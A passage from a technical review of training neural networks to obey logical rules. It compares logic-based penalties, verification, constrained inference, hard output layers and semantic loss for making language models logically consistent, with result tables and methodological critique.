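| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The Gödel and product networks are almost as fragile under the QLL attack as a network that never trained on the rule, even though they look best when tested with their own attacks. Much of this is because the fuzzy penalties in this experiment are flat wherever the rule holds, so a search that starts from a correctly classified image has no gradient to follow. The search therefore finds few violations during training, and few again when it is used to test the trained network.

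QLL keeps the gradient from vanishing by giving each statement a negative number when it holds and a positive one when it fails. If A and B have the numbers a and b, "A and B" becomes (1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), a smooth approximation of the larger of a and b, where p controls how close the approximation is. If p = 1, a = 0.5 and b = −1, the result is 0.70, and 82% of the gradient goes to the violated statement and 18% to the satisfied one. Both statements would still receive a gradient if both held, so the search can move towards a nearby violation.

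On Fashion-MNIST, the rule required an item of clothing to score higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and vice versa. A network trained without a penalty satisfied the rule on 99.9% of random nearby images, but Marabou proved it for only 19.0% of the regions. That share rose to 31.0% with DL2 and to 97.4% with the best QLL setting. The QLL setting reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 84.4%.

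On photographs of dice, where a network must report exactly one face from each opposite pair, QLL reached only 14.7%, compared with 6.2% without a penalty and 3.2% with DL2. The dice test set had 68 images. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 46.0% for MNIST had a standard deviation of 23 points.

These tests favour QLL, but Flinkow and colleagues describe them as demonstrations and have not proved how low the loss must be for the rule to hold. A few months earlier, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* described the choice of logic for this kind of training as unclear.

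Verification often fails on more realistic networks. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 385 photographs to locate the centre of a track for a small robot car. The penalty greatly improved satisfaction of the rule in their tests, but none of the verifiers they tried could prove that the network satisfied it. Some did not support the network's layers, and one returned "unknown".

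Another tool estimated the possible outputs for one photograph when each pixel changed by up to 0.001. In this 112-pixel-wide image, the estimated horizontal position ranged from 8 to 107 with the penalty and from 9 to 107 without it. Such estimates can be much wider than the network's real range, so they neither confirm nor refute the rule.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes translating a specification into a loss as the weakest form of property-driven training. Certified training offers stronger guarantees but can handle fewer kinds of rules. It typically minimizes an upper limit on the worst violation instead of a violation found by a search.

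### Beyond the searched region

The results at smaller radii suggest training on a larger region than the one that matters, as a precaution. DL2 networks trained at a radius of 0.4 passed almost every proof at 0.1. But when Flinkow and colleagues halved the radius in the 2026 MNIST experiment, Marabou still could not prove the rule for any image on networks trained with the fuzzy logics.

Like any other rate measured on held-out data, the share of test images for which a verifier proves the rule can be used to estimate how often the rule holds for new images of the same kind. If the verifier proves that the rule holds in the region around each of 465 out of 500 randomly chosen test images (93%), a developer can be 95% confident that it holds in the regions around at least 87% of such images in general. This does not guarantee that it holds around any particular new image.

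Distribution shift usually takes images outside the boxes. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by nearly 1, far more than 0.4, although a person would hardly notice. Unfamiliar handwriting changes even more. The image experiments above used test images from the same collections as their training images, so they do not test this kind of shift. The earlier bound on violations under shift does not help if the new images could not have occurred in training.

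Training a network on one rule also does not reliably teach it a related one. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that training a network for one kind of robustness does not necessarily give it another.

The approach covers the widest range of situations when a network has only a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. Their paper gives the example of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. One of its rules covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, whether or not the training data include it. A proof of such a rule would hold for all of those situations. Even with so few inputs, boxes can only approximate some conditions. Whether the drone is above its line, for example, depends on two coordinates together, and a box with fixed limits for each coordinate cannot describe that condition exactly.

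## Structured prediction: soft penalties compared with enforced rules

A structured output is a set of labels that must fit together. A ranking must put each item in exactly one position, and the edges of a path must connect. In semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence, a rule may allow each verb only one agent. If a system puts event A before B and B before C, it must also put A before C. In a driving scene, a traffic light cannot be both red and green.

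Most networks predict each label separately, so one mistake can make the whole output invalid. For example, a network might have to mark which of a grid's 24 edges belong to a path. If it labels 86% of the edges correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 24 right less than 3% of the time. Even the 86% may be a weak result, because a network that marks no edges labels about 83% of them correctly when the correct path has four edges.

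### Paths, rankings and terrain maps

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on two such tasks, this time with every training example labelled. The first was to find the shortest path between two points on a 4×4 grid with some edges removed. The second used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The network was given a person's ranking of six of them and had to predict the order of the other four. Its output was 16 yes-or-no answers of the form "item i is in position j", and only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid orderings.

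Ahmed and colleagues later repeated both tasks and added the entropy penalty that applies only to valid answers. They also trained a larger network on terrain maps from the game Warcraft II to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 grid. All the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples. The last column of the table shows the share of valid outputs that were fully correct.

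| Task | Training | Single labels correct | Whole output correct | Output valid | Valid outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | No penalty | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 80% |
| Grid path | Semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% | 41% |
| Grid path | With restricted entropy | 83.0% | 30.1% | 91.6% | 33% |
| Sushi ranking | No penalty | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 37% |
| Sushi ranking | Semantic loss | 72.4% | 15.0% | 69.8% | 21% |
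| Sushi ranking | With restricted entropy | 71.5% | 18.2% | 96.0% | 19% |
| Warcraft path | No penalty | 97.7% | 44.8% | 56.9% | 79% |
| Warcraft path | Semantic loss | 97.7% | 50.9% | 67.4% | 76% |
| Warcraft path | With restricted entropy | 97.9% | 55.0% | 69.8% | 79% |

The sushi figures for semantic loss are from the repeat. Xu and colleagues originally reported 13.6% correct and 55.3% valid.

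The sushi network's single-label accuracy of 75.8% without a penalty means little. Four of the 16 answers are "yes" for every person, so answering "no" throughout would score 75%. A network that is unsure of the order gives each position a probability of around 1/4. These probabilities are all below 1/2, so it answers "no" to everything, which is not an ordering. This probably explains why so few of the network's outputs were valid.

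Semantic loss made outputs much more likely to be valid and fully correct on both of the original tasks, although accuracy on single labels fell by about three points. Both can happen because a valid path can have more wrong labels than an invalid one. An output that misses one edge of the right path is useless as a path but has only one wrong label, whereas a valid path that takes a different route of four edges can have eight.

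However, validity rose much more than correctness. On the grid, adding the restricted entropy made another 21.7% of outputs valid but only another 1.6% correct. For the rankings, it made another 26.2% valid and another 3.2% correct, while a random ordering would be correct 4.2% of the time. Most of the additional valid outputs were therefore wrong. The Warcraft results were better. Semantic loss made another 10.5% of outputs valid and another 6.1% correct. That network already predicted nearly every square correctly, so a valid path close to its original prediction was more likely to be the right one.

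Penalizing the entropy of all outputs, including invalid ones, helped less on every task than penalizing entropy only among valid outputs. With the penalty on all outputs, 75.2% of grid paths and 80.2% of rankings were valid.

### Relations in text and pipes in game levels

Ahmed and colleagues also trained networks to find entities in text and the relations between them. The rules specify which types of entity each relation can link; an employment relation, for example, might require a person and an organization. The networks had a few labelled examples of each relation, and the penalties also applied to the unlabelled training sentences. ACE05 contains several genres of text, and SciERC contains scientific abstracts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A prediction counts as correct only if the relation and both entities are right.

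| Method | ACE05, 5 labels | ACE05, 75 labels | SciERC, 5 labels | SciERC, 75 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 7.2 | 33.0 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Self-training under the rules | 12.8 | 37.2 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 14.5 | 37.4 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic loss | 14.9 | 38.5 | 9.3 | 23.7 |
| Semantic loss with restricted entropy | 18.4 | 41.3 | 8.1 | 25.1 |

The self-training method used an optimizer to find the most probable labels that obeyed the rules, then trained the network on them as if they were correct. This helped less than penalizing violations, possibly because it trained the network on a single set of labels for each sentence, while a penalty lets the network assign probability to several valid sets.

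Ahmed and colleagues write that semantic loss beat the fuzzy penalty throughout, but on SciERC the fuzzy penalty was slightly ahead with three labels and with 15. The differences are within the variation between runs. The training and test sentences came from the same two collections, and the scores do not measure how often the networks broke the rules.

A penalty on generated structures can also lead to vacuous satisfaction. The same researchers trained a network to create Super Mario Bros. levels, in which each pipe consists of several tiles. One rule was that if a tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below it must be the left side of the pipe's body. With a large penalty weight, the network satisfied the rules by creating levels without pipes. Another failure was that it put the pipes in the same places every time.

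The researchers solved both problems by training first without the penalty and then gradually increasing its weight. The share of valid levels almost doubled, and the levels kept about 82% of the pipe tiles. This supports the earlier analysis of if-then rules, since dropping pipes raises the rest of the training loss more once a network has learned to produce them.

### Constrained inference

Constrained inference leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its outputs afterwards. Suppose a system reads two handwritten digits and is given their sum, which is 8. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.55 of being an 8 and 0.40 of being a 3, and the second image a probability of 0.97 of being a 5.

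1. The network's first choice is 8 and 5, which have the wrong sum.
2. A solver compares the pairs that add up to 8. The pair (3, 5) has a probability of 0.40 × 0.97, or 0.39. The pair (8, 0) has at most 0.55 × 0.03, or 0.02.
3. The system outputs 3 and 5.

The correction works because the network's confidence was low for the digit it misread. If its confidence had been high for the 8 and low for the 5, the solver would have changed the 5 instead.

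In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with NeuPSL, a system based on probabilistic soft logic. They trained each network without rules, then used NeuPSL to find a valid output close to the network's prediction. Their tests included ROAD-R, a collection of driving videos with 243 logical requirements, such as the one about red and green lights. With NeuPSL, every output in the table satisfied the rules.

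| Task | Accuracy, network alone | Rules satisfied, network alone | Accuracy with NeuPSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding four-digit numbers (accuracy on digits) | 97.6% | 75.0% | 99.7% |
| Sudoku with handwritten digits (accuracy on digits) | 97.6% | 70.2% | 99.4% |
| Warcraft (cheapest path found) | 80.1% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| ROAD-R (F1 score) | 0.457 | 27.5% | 0.461 |

In the addition task, NeuPSL had the correct sum when making its prediction and the network alone did not, so part of NeuPSL's gain comes from this extra information.

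Enforcing the rules improved accuracy much more in Warcraft than in ROAD-R. NeuPSL repaired the 15.2% of Warcraft paths that were broken, and the share of cheapest paths rose by 9.9 points. If it left the valid paths unchanged, about two-thirds of the repaired paths were also the cheapest. In ROAD-R, it repaired 72.5% of the video frames, but F1 rose by only 0.004. Removing contradictions from a frame's labels does not improve accuracy much if the labels that remain are wrong.

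The Warcraft test maps came from the same collection as the training maps. The ROAD-R test used three separate videos, so the scenes were new, but it was not designed to test distribution shift.

NeuPSL can also apply rules that are only usually true. On two citation networks, it used the rule that scientific papers tend to cite others on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 66.5% on one network and from 80.9% to 81.8% on the other, but both gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

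### MultiplexNet

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2022), in *MultiplexNet*, build the rule into the network's output layer. They first write the rule as a list of cases joined by "or", such as "x is at least 2, or x is at most −2" for a single number x.

1. The network produces an unrestricted number, such as 0.5.
2. Each case has its own formula that turns any number into one that satisfies the case. Here the formulas are g(x) + 2 and −g(−x) − 2, where g(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is always positive. They turn 0.5 into 2.97 and −2.47.
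3. A selector gives each case a probability. Training averages the task loss over the cases with these probabilities as weights, and includes a term that discourages the selector from settling on one case too early.
4. In use, the system outputs the result for a selected case. Every choice satisfies the rule.

They compared this with a DL2 penalty on CIFAR-100, using test images from the standard collection. The rule was a version of DL2's rule about groups of classes. It requires one of the 20 groups to have a high combined probability, so it has 20 cases, one for each group.

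| Method | Correct class | Correct group | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Network designed for the groups | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

The penalty had little effect. MultiplexNet guaranteed that the rule was satisfied and put slightly more images in the right group, but it was slightly less accurate on individual classes.

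In a second experiment, MultiplexNet learned to read digits without labels, using only the fact that the digits in two images add up to the two-digit number in two other images. It read 97.5% of new digits correctly, but this is an average over the five best runs, because the results depended heavily on the random starting point. Hoernle and colleagues chose those runs by their loss, without using the labels.

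The number of cases limits the method. A rule that joins 20 conditions of the form "a or b" with "and" can expand into 2²⁰ (more than a million) cases, and the selector would have to choose among them.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses a layer that removes invalid outputs from a probability distribution. Suppose the rule is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward", and a network gives the three statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Choosing the more probable answer for each statement separately gives green, clear and not forward, which breaks the rule.

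1. The layer starts with the probability of each combination. Treating the statements as independent, the invalid combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.
2. It sets that probability to zero, which leaves a total of 0.496.
3. It divides the other probabilities by 0.496 so that they sum to 1. The combination with all three statements true rises from 0.216 to 0.435.
4. The system outputs the most probable combination, which is now green, clear and forward.

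The total in step 2 is P(rule), which semantic loss also computes with a circuit, but only during training. The layer uses the circuit during both training and prediction, so the network learns with the invalid outputs already removed. The full layer can also represent dependence between the labels, which step 1 assumes are independent.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues reported perfect compliance and higher accuracy than competing methods on paths, rankings and classes arranged in a hierarchy.

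### Penalties and hard layers on the same tasks

The most direct comparison comes from the October 2026 study *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, which trains networks on each of 18 tasks without a rule, with semantic loss, and with a semantic probabilistic layer. The table gives results for human-written rules, averaged over five runs on held-out test data. The percentages are the share of outputs that satisfy the rule, which is always 100% for the layer. The last row averages the published figures for all 18 tasks.

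| Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi ranking | 0.16, 6% | 0.18, 88% | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 0.74, 11% | 0.85, 23% | 0.79 |
| Warcraft | 0.78, 86% | 0.77, 91% | 0.87 |
| ROAD-R | 0.27, 65% | 0.28, 81% | 0.31 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 0.72, 19% | 0.72, 21% | 0.70 |
| MNIST multiplication, binary answers | 0.71, 99% | 0.74, 99% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52, 63% | 0.53, 70% | 0.35 |
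| Average of 18 tasks | 0.71, 74% | 0.72, 83% | 0.73 |

The penalty improved compliance more than accuracy. On the sushi rankings, it raised the share of valid outputs from 6% to 88%, but F1 only from 0.16 to 0.18. On the Kandinsky task, invalid outputs were common and the penalty barely reduced them.

The gains on sudoku were 0.11 to 0.15, compared with a mean of at most 0.02 across all tasks, but they should be treated with some caution. They come from three logically equivalent versions of the rule, one written by people and two by language models, so the spread between them reflects randomness in training or small numerical differences. The F1 scores also varied between runs by about 0.10 without a rule and 0.05 with one.

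On average, the hard layer was only slightly more accurate than the penalty, but on some tasks its results differed greatly from those of a network without a rule. On the sushi task, the layer found 30% of the true labels, compared with 14% for the network without a rule, and about a third of the labels each chose were right. On CIFAR-100, the two found roughly the same share of the true labels, but only 32% of the labels the layer chose were right, compared with 66% for the network without a rule. The layer has to give a complete answer, whereas a network without a rule can leave an uncertain image unlabelled. Having to give a complete answer probably helped on the sushi rankings and hurt on CIFAR-100.

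The comparison may favour the hard layer somewhat. The researchers used a penalty weight of 1 for every task, and they gave the networks trained with semantic loss the same layer sizes they had tuned for the hard layer. Tuning the weight might have increased either compliance or accuracy.

The Warcraft results in the other papers also favour enforcement, but less clearly. Without rules, Ahmed and colleagues' network found the cheapest path on 44.8% of maps, and semantic loss added 6.1 points. Dickens and colleagues' network found it on 80.1% without rules, and constrained inference added 9.9 points. These gains are hard to compare because the starting figures differ widely, although both experiments used the same type of network, and because the 80.1% figure varied by 22 points between runs.

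The methods also have different costs:

- A penalty slows down training, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.
- Constrained inference needs no change to training, but a solver has to run for every prediction. For general rules, finding the best valid output can be NP-hard.
- MultiplexNet evaluates every case of the rule during training.
- A semantic probabilistic layer needs a compiled circuit for both training and prediction. In the October study, the human-written rules compiled for all 18 tasks, but a few correct machine-written versions crashed or stalled.

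*Casper* (2026) proposes another kind of hard layer, which projects the network's predictions onto the valid outputs. The layer is meant to guarantee that outputs obey the rule on large problems, with no engineering beyond writing the rule.

### Valid on every input, but not always correct

A hard layer gives zero probability to invalid outputs whatever the network computes, so its guarantee holds even for a blurred photograph, an unfamiliar city or random noise. Unlike the bounds for penalties, this guarantee does not depend on the number of training examples or on how much the inputs have changed. Constrained inference offers the same guarantee as long as the solver finishes and at least one valid output exists. The compliance rates of the penalized networks above, such as 81% on ROAD-R, were measured on inputs like those in training and could fall under distribution shift.

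An output can satisfy an enforced rule and still be wrong. MultiplexNet satisfied the CIFAR-100 rule on every test image, yet it put 14.6% of them in the wrong group. Because the rule requires high confidence in some group, MultiplexNet was highly confident even when it was wrong. A model can also reach a valid output from the wrong concepts, as in MNIST-Half. And if the rule has exceptions in the new setting, a hard layer will get every one of them wrong.

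Enforcement also removes a useful warning. An output that breaks a true rule must contain a mistake, so a developer can reject it or ask a person to check it. In the grid experiment, 7.0% of the outputs from the network without a penalty would have passed this check, and 80% of those were right. With semantic loss and restricted entropy, 91.6% would have passed, but only a third of those were right. Penalties therefore weaken the warning, while hard layers eliminate it because every output obeys the rule. Constrained inference can preserve it if the developer records how much the solver had to change.

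### When the rule itself is faulty

The October study mainly tested whether language models can write the rules. Three open models, gpt-oss-120b, olmo3-32b-think and qwen3-8b, translated descriptions of the 18 tasks into logic. With detailed descriptions, they produced 41 usable rules in 54 attempts, and 37 of these were exactly equivalent to the human-written rule. With shorter descriptions, about as many were usable, but only 22 of the 40 rules used with the hard layer were known to be equivalent.

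The next table shows some of the worst rules from the shorter descriptions. Each arrow goes from the F1 score with the correct rule to the F1 score with the faulty one. Each percentage is the share of outputs that satisfied the correct rule after training with the faulty one.

| Task | Fault in the rule | Hard layer | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Excludes some valid outputs, allows some invalid ones | 0.87 → 0.32, 100% | 0.85 → 0.67, 73% |
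| Kandinsky, simpler version | Allows only 2% of valid outputs | 0.81 → 0.45, 100% | 0.80 → 0.70, 35% |
| MNIST addition, binary answers | Excludes some valid outputs, allows some invalid ones | 0.98 → 0.55, 99% | 0.98 → 0.65, 69% |
| ROAD-R | Excludes some valid outputs, allows some invalid ones | 0.31 → 0.03, 0% | 0.28 → 0.25, 38% |

In every row, accuracy fell further with the hard layer than with the penalty. If a rule excludes the correct output, the layer can never produce that output, however clear the evidence in the image. A network trained with a penalty can still fit its labels, though this raises its loss. The result is often a compromise between the labels and the rule. On the Kandinsky task, the penalized network satisfied the correct rule less often than a network trained without any rule, which satisfied it 66% of the time.

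Across all the rules from the shorter descriptions, the layer's F1 score was on average 0.12 to 0.15 lower than with the correct rule, depending on which language model wrote the rules. With the penalty, F1 was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than with no rule. With detailed descriptions, the penalty raised compliance by about 10 points on average. With the shorter ones, it raised average compliance by only about 3 points for two of the models and lowered it by 2 points for the third.

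The hard layer was also sensitive to how the models wrote a correct rule. All three produced an equivalent sudoku rule from the shorter description, but the layer's F1 score fell from 0.79 with the human-written version to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.30. With semantic loss, the same three rules scored between 0.82 and 0.89. This is probably because the network supplies the numbers inside the layer's circuit, so a different circuit for the same rule is a different model to train, while semantic loss is the same for every correct circuit.

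Rules that allowed too many outputs did little harm. Two of the CIFAR-10 rules allowed about 19 times as many outputs as the correct rule and lowered the layer's F1 score by 0.06 to 0.07. Exactly correct machine-written rules had lowered it by the same amount, so the extra outputs were probably not the cause. The networks had learned from the labels to avoid the extra outputs. They may not do this under distribution shift, and the layer would still guarantee only that outputs satisfy the weaker rule.

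## Semantic loss applied to a language model's beliefs

A language model can contradict itself from one question to the next. Llama 2 70B, a large open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports this example and uses semantic loss to train models to avoid such contradictions. It calls the resulting models LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent language models". An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), introduced the method and its first experiment.

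### From answers to a loss

The method treats the probability of the answer "yes" as the strength of a belief, and "belief" means nothing more than that here. For the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", one round of training works as follows:

1. Ask the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and read off the probability p that it answers "yes".
2. Ask whether a daffodil is mortal and read off the probability q in the same way.
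3. Insert p and q into the semantic loss, treating the two answers as independent.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss, then move on to the next rule.

Compiling a rule and computing its loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so the logic adds little to the cost of training.

Suppose p = 0.8 and q = 0.3. The rule holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the loss is 0.82. A training step raises q but also lowers p, because the rule holds if a daffodil is not a flower.

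To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact to the rule, which becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only one assignment satisfies the longer rule, the one in which both statements are true. The loss is now

−log(p × q) = −log p − log q = 0.22 + 1.20 = 1.43

Both probabilities now rise, so the model can no longer satisfy the rule vacuously. But the loss is also exactly the cross-entropy for two questions labelled "yes", and the rule contributes only the second label. If the antecedent is false in the data, as in "a computer is a flower", the loss is −log(1 − p), which is the ordinary cross-entropy for a "no" label on the first question, and the second question receives no training signal. In the 2025 paper, Calanzone and colleagues describe the loss for a true antecedent as a special kind of cross-entropy.

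### Seven entities for training and 85 for testing

The facts and rules come from a dataset that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built for *BeliefBank*. Its facts are simple statements such as "a poodle is a dog", each marked true or false. Its rules, mostly drawn from a database of common knowledge called ConceptNet, include "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a dog, X is not a bird".

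Calanzone and colleagues used 2,224 general rules. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities: an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, nearly all animals and plants. The model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters.

Of the 1,072 training facts, 796 are the antecedent of at least one rule, and the other 276 appear only as consequents. In the main experiment, the model received labels for the 796 antecedent facts and had to learn the rest from the rules. In further runs, it received labels for a random subset of all the facts. The table also includes ConCoRD, which uses an external solver to correct the unmodified model's answers.

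| Training | F1, antecedent facts | F1, consequent facts | F1, all facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, corrected by ConCoRD | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy, antecedent facts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, antecedent facts | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy, 5% of all facts | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss, 5% of all facts | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
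| Cross-entropy, 10% of all facts | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cross-entropy, 75% of all facts | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Consistency is 1 minus the conditional violation rate, so it counts only the rules whose antecedent the model accepts. Each row therefore covers a different set of rules. Kassner and colleagues found that the untrained Macaw says "yes" far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom", so its consistency score covers many rules that should not apply.

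The model trained with cross-entropy on antecedent facts, by contrast, learned to answer "no" to almost everything because about 90% of the facts are false. Its F1 score fell to 0.03, and its consistency of 0.72 covers only the few antecedents it still accepted.

The model trained with semantic loss probably did not reach its consistency of 0.99 through vacuous satisfaction, that is, by rejecting true antecedents. Its F1 score on antecedent facts rose from 0.52 before training to 0.79.

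### Learning the rule or learning the labels

In the workshop paper, Calanzone and colleagues suggest the high consistency on new entities shows that the logical structure generalizes. But a model could get the same scores by learning which properties go with which kinds of thing. If it learns that an albatross has wings and a cypress has roots, it may answer correctly about a sparrow and an oak because a sparrow is similar to an albatross and an oak to a cypress. Calanzone and colleagues also think this similarity makes the transfer possible.

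The obvious control would be to derive labels by applying the rules to the 796 known facts, then fine-tune on all of those labels with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither version of the paper reports this control. With the antecedents fixed, and each label weighted by how often the rules use it, the control would minimize the same loss as training with the rules, so the results should match apart from randomness. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned to apply the rules from one that has learned the labels they produce.

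The comparison between 0.99 and 0.72 has a related weakness. The model trained with semantic loss in effect received labels for the consequents of every true antecedent, while the model trained with cross-entropy did not. Those extra labels probably included many more "yes" answers, which would have kept the first model from answering "no" to everything.

The run with 75% of all facts is the closest to the missing control. Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived the others by applying the rules, so many of the labels in that run were probably rule-derived. Ordinary fine-tuning on them reached a consistency of 0.98 and a slightly higher F1 score than semantic loss. Calanzone and colleagues call this a way to "cheat", because the model can learn about the consequents directly. Semantic loss with fixed antecedents teaches the consequents in much the same way, except that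 the labels come from the rules.

Rules save labelling effort by serving as a source of labels when few are available, whatever the model learns from them. With 5% of the facts, or about 54 labels, semantic loss was ahead on both F1 and consistency. With 10%, or about 107 labels, it was ahead by 0.03 on consistency but behind by 0.02 on F1.

Most of the test labels were also generated from the rules, so they are consistent with the rules almost by construction. A model that labeled every fact correctly, treating each one separately, would be almost perfectly consistent without using any rule. When the F1 score is high, high consistency therefore adds little evidence that the model follows the rules.

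The test also reuses the general rules from training and changes only the entities. It includes some new properties, since the test facts involve 601 properties and the training facts only 334, although the training rules may mention some of the others. The published scores do not separate familiar properties from new ones.

A more informative test would change one belief and check whether related beliefs change too. For example, researchers could teach the finished model that an invented animal is a bird, and nothing else about it, then ask whether the animal has feathers. If the model applies the rule, its answer should change. Neither paper reports such a test.

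### The comparison with an external solver

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced ConCoRD, a form of constrained inference, in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. It needs no written rules because a second model estimates which answers entail or contradict each other. A solver then looks for the best combination of answers.

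Suppose the language model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.08. The second model gives a probability of 0.95 that the first statement entails the second. ConCoRD scores each combination of truth values by multiplying the odds of the statements marked true, which are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the first and 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 for the second. If a combination breaks the entailment, ConCoRD also multiplies its score by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

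| Bird | Has feet | Basic score | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| false | true | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| false | false | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With the basic score, the solver labels "a sparrow is a bird" false, which again satisfies the entailment vacuously. To correct this, Mitchell and colleagues multiply a combination's score by the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, if it satisfies the entailment only because the antecedent is false. The best combination is then the one where both statements are true. They report that the correction consistently improved results.

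Kassner and colleagues faced the same problem with an earlier solver and added weak backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", to discourage the solution in which everything is false. These rules could also introduce errors. The language model correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver reversed the answer because rats catch mice and have tails.

In the original experiments, ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the human-written rules instead of estimated ones, the solver reached higher consistency (0.934) but a lower F1 score (0.862).

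LoCo-LM's scores of 0.96 and 0.99 are higher than ConCoRD's, but the two methods had different information. LoCo-LM trained on 796 labelled facts and on the same rules that define the consistency score. ConCoRD used the labelled facts only to tune two settings and had to estimate the relations between answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 107 labelled facts, without any logic, matched ConCoRD's F1 score and came within 0.01 of its consistency.

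LoCo-LM does answer questions faster than ConCoRD, taking 2,405 seconds for the full set compared with 3,669. Training took another 2,124 seconds, so LoCo-LM saves time overall only if the full set is run at least twice.

### Training on one kind of rule and testing on another

The 2025 paper provides a better test of generalization by training on some kinds of rule and measuring others. It used Llama 2 7B and three versions of the loss:

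- Negation: a statement and its negation must receive opposite answers.
- Implication: an if-then rule with its antecedent fixed, as in the daffodil example.
- Combined: both of the above, including the negations of the antecedent and the consequent.

The negation rule is a real soft penalty, because two assignments satisfy it and the loss does not specify which is correct. Under the combined rule, if the antecedent is true, only one assignment remains and the loss is again cross-entropy, now on four answers. If the antecedent is false, the loss still requires the consequent and its negation to receive opposite answers, but does not specify which gets which.

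The table gives averages over four wordings of the question. The implication and reverse implication scores use the model's own beliefs. Reverse implication is the contrapositive expressed in negated sentences, such as "if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and training | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Reverse implication | Perplexity |
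|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 52.3 |
| 7B, two examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 52.3 |
| 70B, none | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 44.9 |
| 7B, cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 67.2 |
| 7B, combined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

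Training on implication almost eliminated violations of implication, but it lowered the negation score from 0.34 to 0.01. The model gave a statement and its negation the same answer about 99% of the time. If it accepted that an albatross is a bird, it nearly always also accepted that an albatross is not a bird. A model that had learned which properties belong to which entities but ignored the word "not" would be expected to behave this way.

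Transfer was no better in the other direction, where training on negation lowered the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14. Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the transfer as positive, including a 19% gain in factual accuracy from negation training, but the averages in their table fall from 0.27 to 0.22.

Training on the combined rule gave the most balanced results, although its F1 and implication scores were more than 0.2 below those of implication training. Reverse implication follows from implication if every statement and its negation receive opposite answers. The combined loss therefore already covers reverse implication, and the score on it is not evidence of transfer to an untrained rule. In a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same training raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.73 and the negation score from 0.42 to 0.80.

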